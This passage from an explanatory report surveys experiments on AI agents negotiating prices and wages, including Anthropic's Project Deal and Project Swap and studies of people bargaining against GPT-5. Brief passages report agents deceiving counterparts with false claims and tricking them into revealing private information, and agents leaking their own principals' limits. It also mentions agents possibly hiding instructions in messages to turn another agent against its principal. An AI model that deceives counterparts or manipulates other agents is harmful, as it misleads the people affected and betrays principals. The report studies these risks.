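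The effect of a capability gap also depended on the game, with outcomes staying more stable in treaty bargaining than in the other two games. A union contract, like a treaty, has many clauses to trade, so unequal agents might do less harm there than in a negotiation over a single salary figure. The evidence for this is weak, though. In an earlier version of the research, a Princeton senior thesis also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), signs of exploitation, defined as getting more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, were strongest in the item and treaty games. Preliminary results in the thesis also suggested that stronger agents can keep or extend their advantage when more than two parties negotiate, partly through coalitions.

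When two models bargain, it can be hard to tell whether one did well or the other did badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, avoided this problem by testing 13 models in the same 1,800 negotiations against a scripted counterpart. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal but differed in how much of the surplus they captured. An employer or worker who judged an agent by how often it reached agreement would miss this difference.

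### Bargaining styles and opening offers

General ability doesn't fully explain which agent wins. Liang and Xu ran 1,440 negotiations between the top models of three companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro captured an average of 66.7% of the surplus as the buyer and 47.9% as the seller. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is also highly capable, but it captured only 27.3% as the seller. In the running example, a worker represented by Qwen3-Max would be paid about $75,460, compared with $79,580 for one represented by Gemini 3 Pro.

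Opening offers may partly explain the results. Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering costs. As the seller, Qwen3-Max mostly responded with its cost plus a margin. Liang and Xu observed these differences but didn't test whether they caused the results.

Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Rationality*, found a similar pattern among six slightly older models. Each model played 120 games in each role of a sale where the seller's minimum was 40 and the buyer's maximum was 60. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to do better than its opponents in both roles. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was a strong seller and a poor buyer. GPT-4.1 mini did badly in both roles and much worse than GPT-4.1, even though the two had similar scores on general tests. The researchers found that improved reasoning did not lead the models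 to converge on one rational strategy.

The researchers also looked for anchoring, the tendency of a first figure to pull later ones toward it. Across 100 games in which a model played against itself, with limits that varied from game to game, the correlation between the opening and final prices was about 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where 1 would mean that the opening predicted the final price perfectly. A correlation can't prove that the opening caused the result. Sellers with quite different minimums often opened at the same round figure of 50, which suggests that the openings weren't well reasoned.

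If opening offers do have this effect, a hiring agent's default settings matter a good deal. The Orbis agent opens at the midpoint of the advertised range, and a worker's agent that started from that figure could lose the worker money without making any obvious mistake.

Who makes the first offer matters less than the amount offered. In Liang and Xu's simulations, buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they went first and 52.8% when they went second, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. With both sides fully informed, Rubinstein's formula predicts a difference of about 8 points, averaged over the same patience settings.

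### Agents that give away limits or waste information

An agent that knows its principal's limit may reveal it. Zhu and colleagues instructed the buyers' agents not to disclose their budgets unless necessary, but many revealed them as soon as the seller asked. Some sellers then quoted a price close to the budget, even when that price was above retail, and the buyers' agents accepted.

The same thing happened to sellers in *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025). Four small OpenAI models each bargained against a copy of itself over a house for which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. With three of the models, the seller's agent often disclosed its minimum early. People bargaining over the same house in an earlier study had settled at a median of $230,000, the midpoint, while the AI medians ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. With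 two of the models, the typical seller got only the minimum, which for a worker would mean being hired at the reservation wage.

Generous limits can also lead an agent to bargain less hard. In the product experiment, agents with large budgets tended to accept any price below the budget, and the average discount differed by almost 9 points between the most and least favorable budget levels. Part of that gap arises because a buyer with a small budget can only buy at a low price. Still, a worker who would accept $70,000 might do better to tell the agent that the minimum is $75,000, at the risk of losing a job that pays $72,000.

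Knowing the other side's priorities helps less than one would expect. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of the same model, Qwen3-235B, negotiate ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. In some trials, one agent received a ranked list of its counterpart's priorities. This resembles a negotiation in which an employer and a worker use equally good models but have unequal data.

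The informed side often failed to benefit. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better than in trials where neither side had one, and the seller did worse. The models' written reasoning identified the counterpart's priorities correctly and early, but the models then gave the counterpart what it wanted without asking for enough in return. When both sides had lists, their combined score rose slightly, from 1.096 to 1.148 on a scale where each side's ideal deal counts as 1.

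Cosentino and colleagues tried to correct this by requiring the agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. The price in the first proposal predicted the final agreement much better than either side's actual priorities did.

This is the best evidence that an employer's data won't automatically lower pay, but the danger remains. The lists ranked priorities but didn't include the worst deal the counterpart would accept. An employer that could predict a worker's reservation wage could have ordinary software set the final offer and use the language model only to present it.

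### Patience and outside options, compared with theory

Liang and Xu also used their experiment to test bargaining theory. They told both agents each side's discount factor, which measures how patient that side is. Their benchmark was Feng and colleagues' extension of Rubinstein's game, which allows for the buyer's private information.

More patient agents got a larger share of the surplus, but their advantage was smaller than theory predicts. When the buyer had a discount factor of 0.9 and the seller 0.4, buyers got 71% of the surplus, compared with about 91% in the benchmark. With the factors reversed, buyers got 40%, compared with 13% in the benchmark. If the employer is the patient buyer in the running example, the benchmark wage is $71,800, and the agents' split gives about $75,800. Where the benchmark split was extreme, all nine models reached more even splits. The agents also took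 an average of 2.98 rounds to agree, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark.

Patience had by far the largest effect on the split of any factor varied in the main experiment. Liang and Xu could explain only 15% of the variation in the split, and patience accounted for 90% of that, or about 14% of the total. The unexplained variation includes differences between the companies' models, which this calculation left out, and differences between repeated runs of the same negotiation.

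These discount factors were set in the prompt, so a worker who needs money soon can still tell an agent to bargain as if there were no hurry. Liang and Xu call the agent's setting strategic patience and the principal's real cost of waiting economic patience, and they tested whether the two should match. For sellers whose true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more on average when the prompt gave it as 0.9. For sellers whose true factor was 0.9, every model earned the most on average when the prompt gave the true factor. There was no such simple rule for buyers. When their true factor was 0.9, five models did better if the prompt gave a lower one.

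A worker under moderate pressure might therefore gain by giving an agent patient instructions. The experiment made this easier than it would be in real talks, because the counterpart also received the false figure and had no reason to doubt it. An employer that knew the applicant was unemployed would be harder to convince. The employer could also use the same trick, and Liang and Xu didn't test what happens when both sides choose their settings strategically.

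Outside options had even less of their predicted effect. Shah and colleagues repeated the house negotiation in six versions, varying each side's outside option and time pressure. When the agents also had details of the house and its neighborhood, GPT-4o-mini settled at a median of $225,000 and GPT-4.1-nano at $235,000, whether the seller's position was strong or weak. An agent like this would fail to use a worker's rival job offer as leverage or to exploit a worker who had none.

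The researchers also concluded that better models don't bargain better. They tested only four small models from one company, which isn't enough to support such a general claim, and the larger experiments contradict it.

### What better instructions can do

Two people with the same model can still have unequal agents if one writes better instructions. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, studied this in a competition run from MIT. The 278 participants wrote instructions for agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the agents then conducted 180,098 negotiations. In the final round they bargained over a rental contract, the price of a chair, and an employment contract between a recruiter and a job candidate. The employment contract makes this competition closer to labor negotiation than the other simulations are, but the main results combine it with the rental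 contract.

Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate how warm and how dominant each set of instructions was. Warm agents were friendly and understanding of the counterpart's needs, while dominant ones were firm and pressed their own. Warm agents scored higher overall because they reached more deals. When negotiations ended in agreement, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more than less dominant ones. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal," whose creator told it to use ruthless tactics. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value for itself.

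Warmth paid off because the counterparts were willing to leave the negotiation, which many job applicants are not. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, said in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth "may matter less when the power imbalance is extreme," since a side with very poor alternatives may stay even if it is treated badly. A cold agent might therefore lose an employer few deals with people who urgently need work, but it could easily lose a worker the job.

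The overall winner, an agent called NegoMate, followed instructions to prepare for every negotiation by analyzing its role, judging how important each issue was and deciding when to walk away. GPT-4o-mini doesn't reason at length unless told to, while newer models do so by default, so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that extra reasoning doesn't reliably help. A union or a careers office could write a good set of instructions once and give it to every worker, which would cost much less than buying all of them a better model.

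Good manners and preparation worked, but so did deception. One of the agents that claimed the most value tricked its counterparts into revealing private information, so any negotiating agent needs protection against manipulation.

### What the simulations leave out

The researchers invented the agents' preferences and stated them exactly. A real worker has to decide how much a shorter commute or a flexible schedule is worth, then explain it to the agent. Some people will do this badly, and even an agent that negotiates excellently can't correct for it. Unlike in Anthropic's Project Deal, nobody's own money or belongings were at stake.

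Most of the experiments also isolated two parties from any wider market. Liang and Xu gave both sides nothing if the talks failed, to study bargaining alone. In hiring, equally capable agents could still produce a very unequal deal if one principal could walk away without serious harm and the other couldn't.

All of the models are now out of date, and this affects some results more than others. GPT-4o-mini accepted loss-making contracts in 36.2% of negotiations in Liang and Xu's main experiment, more often than any other model there. The competition ran entirely on GPT-4o-mini, and Shah and colleagues also used it, so newer models probably no longer show some of the behavior observed in those two studies. Unequal splits are more likely to persist, because they also appeared between the strongest models in these experiments. A worker's future agent may never accept less than the reservation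 wage but still regularly get less of the surplus than the employer's agent.

Finally, these experiments did not simulate what happens after a deal. The competition used only one-off encounters, so its agents could not retaliate later for bad treatment. A worker who feels cheated can work less hard, and a union will face the same employer when the contract expires, so an employer might hold back from pressing its advantage. But it might also learn more about its workers in each round of talks and press harder in the next. We can't tell from these experiments which effect would be larger.

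## Two markets where unequal agents traded real goods

Anthropic has run two markets in which agents traded its employees' belongings. Unlike in the simulations, the agents represented people who had real preferences and took some of the goods home. Both markets compared stronger models with weaker ones, though neither involved wages. The first also tested whether people could tell which kind of model had represented them.

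### How Project Deal worked

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long secondhand market among 69 employees at the company's San Francisco office in December 2025. Each had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for their purchases and sales. Claude interviewed each participant for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each participant's answers into instructions for their agent.

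The agents then traded on Slack, the company's messaging platform. Software called on them in random order to list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They did all of this in ordinary language. Participants couldn't step in, even to approve a sale. Anthropic says it doesn't think anyone should deploy agents this way in the real world.

Anthropic ran four versions of the market with the same people. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Random assignment let the researchers compare how the same person did, and what the same object sold for, under each model.

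Participants exchanged goods in only one of the four runs, and everyone had an Opus agent in that run, so nobody lost money to a better agent. But participants didn't learn which run would count until they had filled in a survey about all four, which gave them a reason to take every set of results seriously.

### What the stronger model earned

In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth a total of just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. The table shows the effect of having Opus rather than Haiku. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the choice of model had no effect.

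| Outcome | Difference with Opus | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.1% |
| Likelihood that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 5.7% |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | 3.0% |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | 1.5% |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 37.8% |

Two extra deals is a large gain, since the average participant took part in fewer than six per run. The price differences are also substantial compared with the median sale price of $12 and the average of $20.05. Combined, they imply that an item would cost about $5 more if an Opus agent sold it to a Haiku agent than if the roles were reversed.

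Some of the gap probably came from opening prices. When Opus sold a lab-grown ruby, it asked $60, and several interested agents bid the price up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and came down to $35. The same buyer bought the same seller's broken folding bike for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

Although people were assigned models at random, the sales that took place were not random. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents found better trading partners, the price figures may overstate the model's effect. That would matter little to a worker, who gains as much from an agent that finds a more eager employer as from one that haggles well.

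The extra deals Opus users made are harder to relate to a labor market. The four runs averaged about 196 deals, and the all-Opus run that counted had 186, so there is no clear sign that giving everyone Opus increased trade. Opus users may have made some of their extra deals at the expense of Haiku users, much as an applicant with a better agent might get a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else.

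Both models in Project Deal came from one company. In Liang and Xu's contests, a more capable model didn't reliably have an advantage over a less capable one from another company, so a worker can't conclude from Project Deal that the most capable model on the market will get the best salary.

### Losses that participants did not notice

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides and each extreme meant unfair to one of them. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked their overall results from the four runs. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

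If workers can't tell that an agent has cost them money, they won't complain, and most protections at work depend on someone complaining. An applicant has to ask for more, and a union member has to bring a grievance. An employer whose software slightly underpaid everyone could truthfully report no complaints.

Consent also means less if workers can't estimate, even afterwards, what it costs them to use a free agent or negotiate through the employer's software. Competition between agents wouldn't necessarily help, because customers have no reason to leave an agent whose poor results they can't see. In the survey, 46% of participants said they would pay for an agent like the one they had.

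The researchers could see the loss because they compared many sales of the same items under different models, which an applicant with a single result can't do.

However, the survey can't show how general the finding is. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer the same model for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The actual result of 17 is consistent with no preference, but also with nearly 80% of people preferring Opus. The satisfaction ratings are similarly imprecise, and the true difference could plausibly be as large as 0.7 points in favor of Opus. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey.

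Preferring the Haiku run wasn't necessarily a mistake either. The runs led to different purchases, and someone might sensibly pay $5 too much for something they really wanted. Opposite errors could also cancel out in the fairness averages. If one end of the scale meant unfair to the seller and the other unfair to the buyer, the deals of an agent that charged too little when selling and paid too much when buying would still average about 4.

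Workers might be more alert than these participants, because a salary matters more than the price of a used bike and they can compare it with what coworkers earn. But the participants saw the results of all four runs before ranking them, whereas a job applicant never sees what a better agent would have obtained.

### What the agents didn't know about their principals

In the second market, which Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes as a more controlled sequel, agents traded books. According to Colliander, 201 employees at six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Each employee's agent then pitched the book and bargained for another on an open trading floor.

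To measure how well the agents knew the people they represented, Anthropic had each participant rank ten books and compared that ranking with the agent's. Agents put a given pair of books in the same order as their participants 61% of the time, when guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but an agent that misjudges so many pairs will often bargain for the wrong book.

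The agents performed well once trading began. The market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about the participants, which is one reason the researchers suggest testing whether an agent has understood its client. Project Deal had a similar problem, where one agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

An agent can misunderstand many more things about a job than about a book. If it doesn't know that a worker has to leave at three to collect a child from school, it may trade flexible hours for another $1,000 in salary. The employer's agent has an easier task, because the employer has already written down its pay range and benefits and can correct the agent's instructions after each hire. Two copies of the same model could therefore serve the worker less well than the employer, because what the worker wants is harder to describe.

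A longer interview would probably help, and would cost far less than a better model. But it would also give the agent more information to reveal, and agents revealed their price limits here, as they had in the simulations. In Project Deal, an Opus agent looking for a bike said in its first post that it could spend up to $100.

### Why tough instructions gained so little

In Project Swap, half the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure everyone got a book they liked. Colliander reports that the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Anthropic also reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Upgrading an agent from Haiku to Opus raised its score by roughly 0.12, about six times as much as ruthlessness did.

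Instructions had little effect in Project Deal either. One participant told Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first," while another wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler." Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining weren't significantly more likely to sell their items, and aggressive buyers didn't pay less. The aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher on average. After the researchers accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance.

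That adjustment may remove part of the effect it was meant to isolate, since asking for a high price is one of the main ways to bargain hard. The aggressive sellers may have gained by asking for more, or they may have owned more valuable things. Participants chose their own instructions, so the data can't separate the two explanations. Project Swap is better evidence on this point because Anthropic set the instructions itself.

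The supply-contract simulations seem to contradict the results from both markets. When Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with GPT-5-mini, buyers got about 67% of the surplus if the prompt made them the more patient side and about 26% if it made the seller more patient. This difference of about 40 percentage points was far larger than the 17 points that capability produced. On the running example's $20,000 surplus, the patience setting would be worth about $8,000 and the capability gap $3,400.

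Telling an agent to be "ruthless" leaves it to decide what that implies for its next offer, whereas giving it a discount factor reduces how much it values a deal with each round that passes. With a factor of 0.9, a profit agreed in the third round counts for 81% of its face value. With a factor of 0.4, it counts for only 16%, so the agent has a strong reason to accept a poor offer immediately.

In the supply-contract simulations, the counterpart also knew the number and could exploit it by holding out. Those agents got nothing if the talks failed, while an agent in Anthropic's markets could leave a stubborn counterpart and try someone else, so toughness should gain less in those markets.

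Real products may not offer a patience setting. Liang and Xu point out that purchasing systems such as Pactum's instead give the agent contract terms, permitted ranges and fallback rules. When Liang and Xu removed discounting from the prompt, talks lengthened from 3.39 rounds to 4.02, but the agents achieved about as much of the possible surplus. A worker would probably do better to give an agent concrete limits, such as a minimum salary or an earliest date for accepting an offer, than to tell it to be tough.

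Anthropic doubts that its agents were simply bad at following instructions. One participant asked for the voice of an exasperated cowboy, and the agent kept it up through listings, offers and a tearful deal for the bike. But keeping up a voice is easier than holding out for a price, so the agents may still have been less aggressive than their principals wanted.

Other research has found that the person behind the agent matters more. Imas, Lee and Misra had people write prompts for agents that then negotiated for them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) reports that outcomes in their study varied more than when people negotiated with each other. Anthropic acknowledges the tension with its own finding. The findings may differ because Project Deal's participants only answered interview questions and Anthropic produced the prompts, which may have evened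 out differences in prompt-writing skill.

The advantage of using a stronger model also depends on how much stronger it is. Opus and Haiku were the top and bottom of Anthropic's range, so two models closer in strength would probably get more similar results.

### From used goods to wages

A person with the weaker model gets a worse price, whether buying or selling, and this is the result most likely to carry over to labor negotiations. Project Deal found it with real people's preferences, and the product simulations had found it with invented ones. The size of the effect doesn't carry over. Opus sellers gained about 13% of the average price, which would be $9,750 on a $75,000 salary, nearly half the surplus in the running example. Agents have less room to move a salary, because most employers have a pay range and some idea of what their competitors offer, whereas a used ruby has no obvious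 price.

With a salary at stake, people would presumably spend more than ten minutes briefing their agent and would check an offer before accepting it. This would prevent the worst mistakes, but a worker who approved an offer still wouldn't know how much more the employer would have paid.

A small loss in starting salary also recurs every year, unlike a loss in a single sale. If a weaker agent lowers a worker's starting salary by $2,000 and the worker gets a 3% raise every year, the loss adds up to about $22,900 over ten years. In Project Deal, participants both bought and sold, made several trades each, and had the same chance of getting the weaker model. A worker, by contrast, is always the seller, usually has one main job, and is likely to face an employer with the better agent each time.

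The effect of a continuing relationship is less clear. Project Deal's participants already worked together, and the one who didn't want to seem like a haggler said this was why. A new hire has more reason to worry, because they're bargaining with their future employer. The small gain from ruthlessness in Project Swap suggests that a worker would lose little by telling an agent to be considerate, at least against other Claude agents. An employer that wants to keep its staff could reason the same way. But Project Deal ended when people exchanged their goods, so it can't show whether a hard bargain later damages a relationship.

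Both markets were also friendlier than many pay negotiations. A participant who failed to sell some ping-pong balls lost almost nothing, while a failed job negotiation can leave someone without an income. Anthropic says it didn't make Project Deal especially competitive or adversarial, and warns that agents working for companies may have very different incentives. They might try to trick a counterpart's agent into revealing private information, or hide instructions in their messages to make that agent act against its principal.

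## People bargaining against an AI agent

Several recent experiments have put people in roughly the position of a job applicant who has no AI agent and must negotiate pay with an employer's agent. None of these experiments had a real salary at stake.

### Trained students against GPT-5

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had students at an elite American business school bargain with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. The student and the agent exchanged messages for up to six rounds. Each side knew only what the possible deals were worth to itself and what it would get if the talks failed.

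In one scenario, called Main Street, the students sold a small property to the agent and negotiated only the price. The two sides had a surplus of $200,000 to divide. In the 68 negotiations that the researchers analyzed, the students took an average of 39.7% of it and the agent took 60.3%, a gap too large to attribute to chance. A worker who got 39.7% of the surplus in the running example would earn $77,940.

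Half of these students faced plain GPT-5. The other half faced a version that took private notes on the student's priorities and planned each message before writing it. The agent's average gain was $116,279 without these extra steps and $124,824 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. An employer using an ordinary model and a simple prompt might therefore do well against applicants.

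The 60–40 split may not reflect skill alone, because every student was a seller and the researchers didn't test students against human buyers. They also ran a similar scenario between agents only, over the price of a contractor's job, and their estimates imply that one role would get about 60% of the surplus there even if both agents were equally skilled.

The other scenario, Hire Talent, is closer to labor negotiation. A recruiter and a job candidate bargain over seven terms, including salary, bonus, start date and location, and trades between terms can enlarge the surplus. In 40 negotiations, the students took an average of 53.8% of the surplus and the agent 46.2%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the students' true average could plausibly be anywhere from 44.5% to 62.9%. If salary were the only term, that range would run from $78,900 to $82,580 in the running example.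 These results make a big advantage for either side unlikely, but a study of this size could easily miss a small one.

Half of the students played the recruiter, which appears to be the stronger role. The researchers' estimates from games between two agents in the same scenario imply that the recruiter would get 52% to 58% of the surplus if both sides were equally skilled. If the role gave students the same advantage, those playing the candidate would have averaged 46% to 51%.

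The students may have held their own in Hire Talent because there were several terms to trade rather than only a price, or because they had just received coaching on how to trade terms. Zhu, Cui and colleagues didn't run Hire Talent without the coaching, so we can't tell which. If the coaching explains the better result, a short lesson before a pay negotiation could help an applicant considerably.

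Both analyses also excluded negotiations that ended without a deal (7 of 89 in Main Street and 4 of 55 in Hire Talent), so the averages don't include the losses from failed talks.

A person might still gain from bargaining with an agent that is good at finding trades. In another job-offer scenario, pairs of students achieved 87.4% of the possible surplus on average, while two copies of plain GPT-5 achieved 96.0%. If an applicant and an agent together did as well as the two copies, the applicant could accept 46% of the surplus they achieved and still get slightly more than from an even split with another person.

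### Why real applicants may do worse

The students had practiced negotiation for a semester, and their instructions stated what each term was worth to them, which real applicants have to work out for themselves. In a study by Herbst and Schwarz that the researchers cite, students with some negotiation training did better than untrained students and about as well as professionals. Most applicants have had no such training, so they would probably do worse than the students.

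The students also did not depend on the result to pay their rent. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite an experiment between people in which showing anger won concessions only from counterparts with poor alternatives. They also argue that an agent can stay firm against emotional appeals that might soften a human negotiator. An applicant who badly needs the job could be under much more pressure than a student, and would be less likely to win sympathy from an agent than from a person.

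The students' rewards may have given them less reason to bargain well. They received course credit, individual feedback and, if they reached a deal, a chance at a $200 lottery prize. None of these rewards increased with the student's share, and the lottery gave them a reason to accept a poor offer rather than risk no deal. The researchers respond by citing a review of 74 experiments, which found that the size of financial incentives made no substantial difference to average bargaining behavior. Even so, an applicant may prepare for weeks, ask friends for advice and take a day to answer an offer, none of which was possible in a six-round exercise.

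GPT-5 didn't have the hiring data that an employer's agent could use. An applicant also can't easily check what an agent says about the employer's budget or rules. Zhu, Cui and colleagues used GPT-5 to look for false factual claims, such as an invented instruction from a boss, in negotiations between agents. They found about one false claim for every three messages from GPT-5.2 and one for every nine from Grok 4. Agents that made more false claims than their opponents took slightly more of the surplus. The researchers didn't report how often GPT-5 misled the students.

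The draw in Hire Talent is also weak evidence about current models. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and more capable models have since replaced it. In simulated contests, stronger models usually took more from weaker counterparts, so a current model might beat the same students. But a newer model isn't always a tougher bargainer. When agents haggled over the contractor's price without the extra planning steps, GPT-5 finished clearly ahead of GPT-5.2, which came out four months later. Finding out how people would do against a current model would require repeating the experiment with one.

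### How far an agent can push

An agent that makes tough offers gains only if the other side doesn't refuse too many of them. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* compared 216 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program written for the game. Players in groups of three traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each of them, without knowing what the chips were worth to the others.

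The special program was a Bayesian agent, which updates its estimates as evidence comes in. It started with every value the other players might place on their chips and ruled some out each time a player accepted or refused a trade. It then proposed the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. It usually asked for more chips than it offered, and the other players often refused. Even so, groups of Bayesian agents achieved 74% to 80% of the possible gains, compared with 54% to 69% for groups of people or of GPT-4o agents. Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42% to 45%.

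An employer could use the same method in pay talks, since each refusal rules out some of the reservation wages a worker might have. But *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* can't show how people would react to it, because every group contained only one kind of player. The Bayesian agents accepted any trade that left them better off, which people don't always do. A proposer whose offer was refused lost only one of its three turns, while an applicant who gets an insulting offer may leave.

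*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) tested people's reactions to bargaining with AI, using 78 participants at the University of Osaka. In each of ten rounds, two players had up to three turns to agree on how to split 100 points. Player 1 made the first and third offers, and player 2 made the second. Each turn of delay reduced player 1's points to 60% of their value and player 2's to 40%.

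If both players cared only about points, player 1 could demand everything on the last turn. Player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 points on the second turn to get a deal and would keep 40, worth only 16 after the delay. So player 1 could offer 16 points at the start, and player 2 would have no reason to refuse.

GPT-5.4 offered much more than that, opening with 40 points in 253 of 260 rounds. People accepted 86.0% of its offers below an even split and 85.3% of such offers from another person. In the last five rounds, they were more willing to accept a low offer from the agent than from a person. People who faced the agent also reported less anger and disappointment.

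This suggests that an employer might meet slightly less resistance if software made a low offer than if a recruiter did. But Fu and colleagues cite an experiment by Borthakur and colleagues in which people refused disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than similar offers from a person. Because GPT-5.4 almost never offered less than 40 points, the Osaka experiment also can't show how low an agent's offers could be before people began to refuse them.

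People were even more willing to accept low offers when the agent's earnings could affect another participant's payment. In that case, they accepted 97.6% of offers below an even split, perhaps because refusing could have reduced that person's payment. An employer's agent also earns money for someone else, but applicants may care less about a company's profits than participants did about each other's pay.

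The agent's refusals were often mistakes. In the version where its earnings benefited nobody, GPT-5.4 turned down a person's opening offer 20 times, and each time it then proposed a split worth less to it than the offer it had refused. An applicant who kept negotiating after a refusal could sometimes benefit from such an error, unless the employer used separate code to check each offer.

### How people treat a counterpart labeled AI

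In the Osaka experiment, people made lower opening offers to the AI agent, GPT-5.4, than to another person, averaging 38.2 points compared with 41.7. Those who moved first also earned more against the agent (56.3 points) than against another person (51.4). If job applicants are as willing to bargain hard with an AI agent, they may recover some of what they lose to its skill.

In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three, and labeled some of them as AI on the other players' screens. Players didn't know their own labels. At least two players had to agree on how to split 12 points, so two could leave the third with nothing. Because people played every part, the experiment could separate the effect of the AI label from the effect of an agent's behavior.

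In mixed groups, the players labeled AI earned about 18% less. A player labeled human who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.33 points to the human and 2.39 to the supposed AI. The players labeled AI also joined slightly fewer agreements, 83.5% compared with 88.2%, but most of the earnings gap came from worse terms in the agreements they joined.

The gap was almost the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. A worker who sends an agent to bargain with a human recruiter could therefore get a lower offer just because the agent is labeled as an AI. A recruiter with several candidates could also favor those who negotiate for themselves. Godazgar and colleagues didn't test two-party talks, where neither side can be left out, but the lower opening offers fit the Osaka result.

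Other experiments suggest the opposite. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human* (2026) studied 1,395 people in the UK in an auction contest and found that they held back against a rival labeled an optimizing machine. Fu and colleagues also describe consumer experiments by Shen and Jin, in which people moved their counteroffers less when bargaining with an algorithm because they thought its offers were more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds.

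According to Vaccaro and Curhan, the evidence on how people respond to AI counterparts is mixed. This may be because people take more from a machine when they think it has no feelings or needs, and less when they think it has calculated the right answer. Pay software is likely to give the second impression, especially if it presents its offer as based on market data. The lowest-paid applicants might then be the least likely to challenge a figure that the employer chose to suit itself.

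### Job candidates facing an AI hiring manager

In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 116 people played job candidates who negotiated with an AI hiring manager over a start date and a salary between $100,000 and $120,000. Some could see parts of the agent's reasoning as they negotiated, which made them rate the agent as less truthful and themselves as less successful. Seeing how an agent plans to hold down their pay may make candidates trust it less without helping them get higher pay.

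The evidence for this is thin. Each of the experiment's two versions had 58 participants spread over five agent designs, and only one design hid the reasoning, so the comparison probably rests on about a dozen people in each version. The experiment also had no human hiring manager for comparison, so it can't show whether an agent lowers pay.

When Cohen and colleagues had a language model play the candidate, an agreeable personality lowered the candidate's score. Among the real participants, agreeableness had little effect, though few of them were disagreeable. An employer or regulator that tested a hiring agent only on simulated candidates could therefore misjudge which people the agent would disadvantage.

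People seem to expect to trust an AI counterpart less than a human one and to feel less satisfied after negotiating with it. Fu and colleagues cite a study by Sondern and colleagues that found this when people imagined an upcoming employment negotiation. Giving the AI an avatar didn't help.

Real applicants have been more willing to deal with AI, at least when pay wasn't under discussion. Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job* describes a field experiment in which Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. It reports that 78% of those who had a choice picked the AI, and only 3.2% of candidates ended the AI interview because they disliked dealing with an AI. An employer that added pay negotiation to such an interview might therefore lose few applicants at the start, although people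 may feel differently once the agent is bargaining over their salary.

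## AI pay advice and agents for workers

A worker who faces an employer's AI agent could use AI too, either for advice beforehand or as an agent that bargains for them. The evidence suggests that this help can raise workers' pay, though more for some than for others, and that it leaves the employer with much of its advantage.

### A simulated job market with a salary prediction tool

Sites such as Glassdoor collect pay reports from workers and use them to predict what a job should pay. *Who Benefits from Salary Prediction Tools?*, an undated working paper by Kamp, Creel and Fazelpour, simulates a market of 100 equally productive workers and five firms to see who gains from such a tool. Wages run in six steps from 0, what a worker gets without a job, to 1, the full value of the work to the firm. In the paper's running example, 0 stands for $70,000 and 1 for $90,000.

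In each of 20,000 rounds, every firm chose a source of pay data, such as its own employees' wages or a benchmark shared with other firms, and used it to set a secret maximum wage. Each worker then picked a firm and either asked it for a wage or made no request. The firm accepted any request up to its maximum. A worker whose request failed had a 25% chance of losing their current job in a safer market and a 50% chance in a riskier one. Both sides learned by trial and error.

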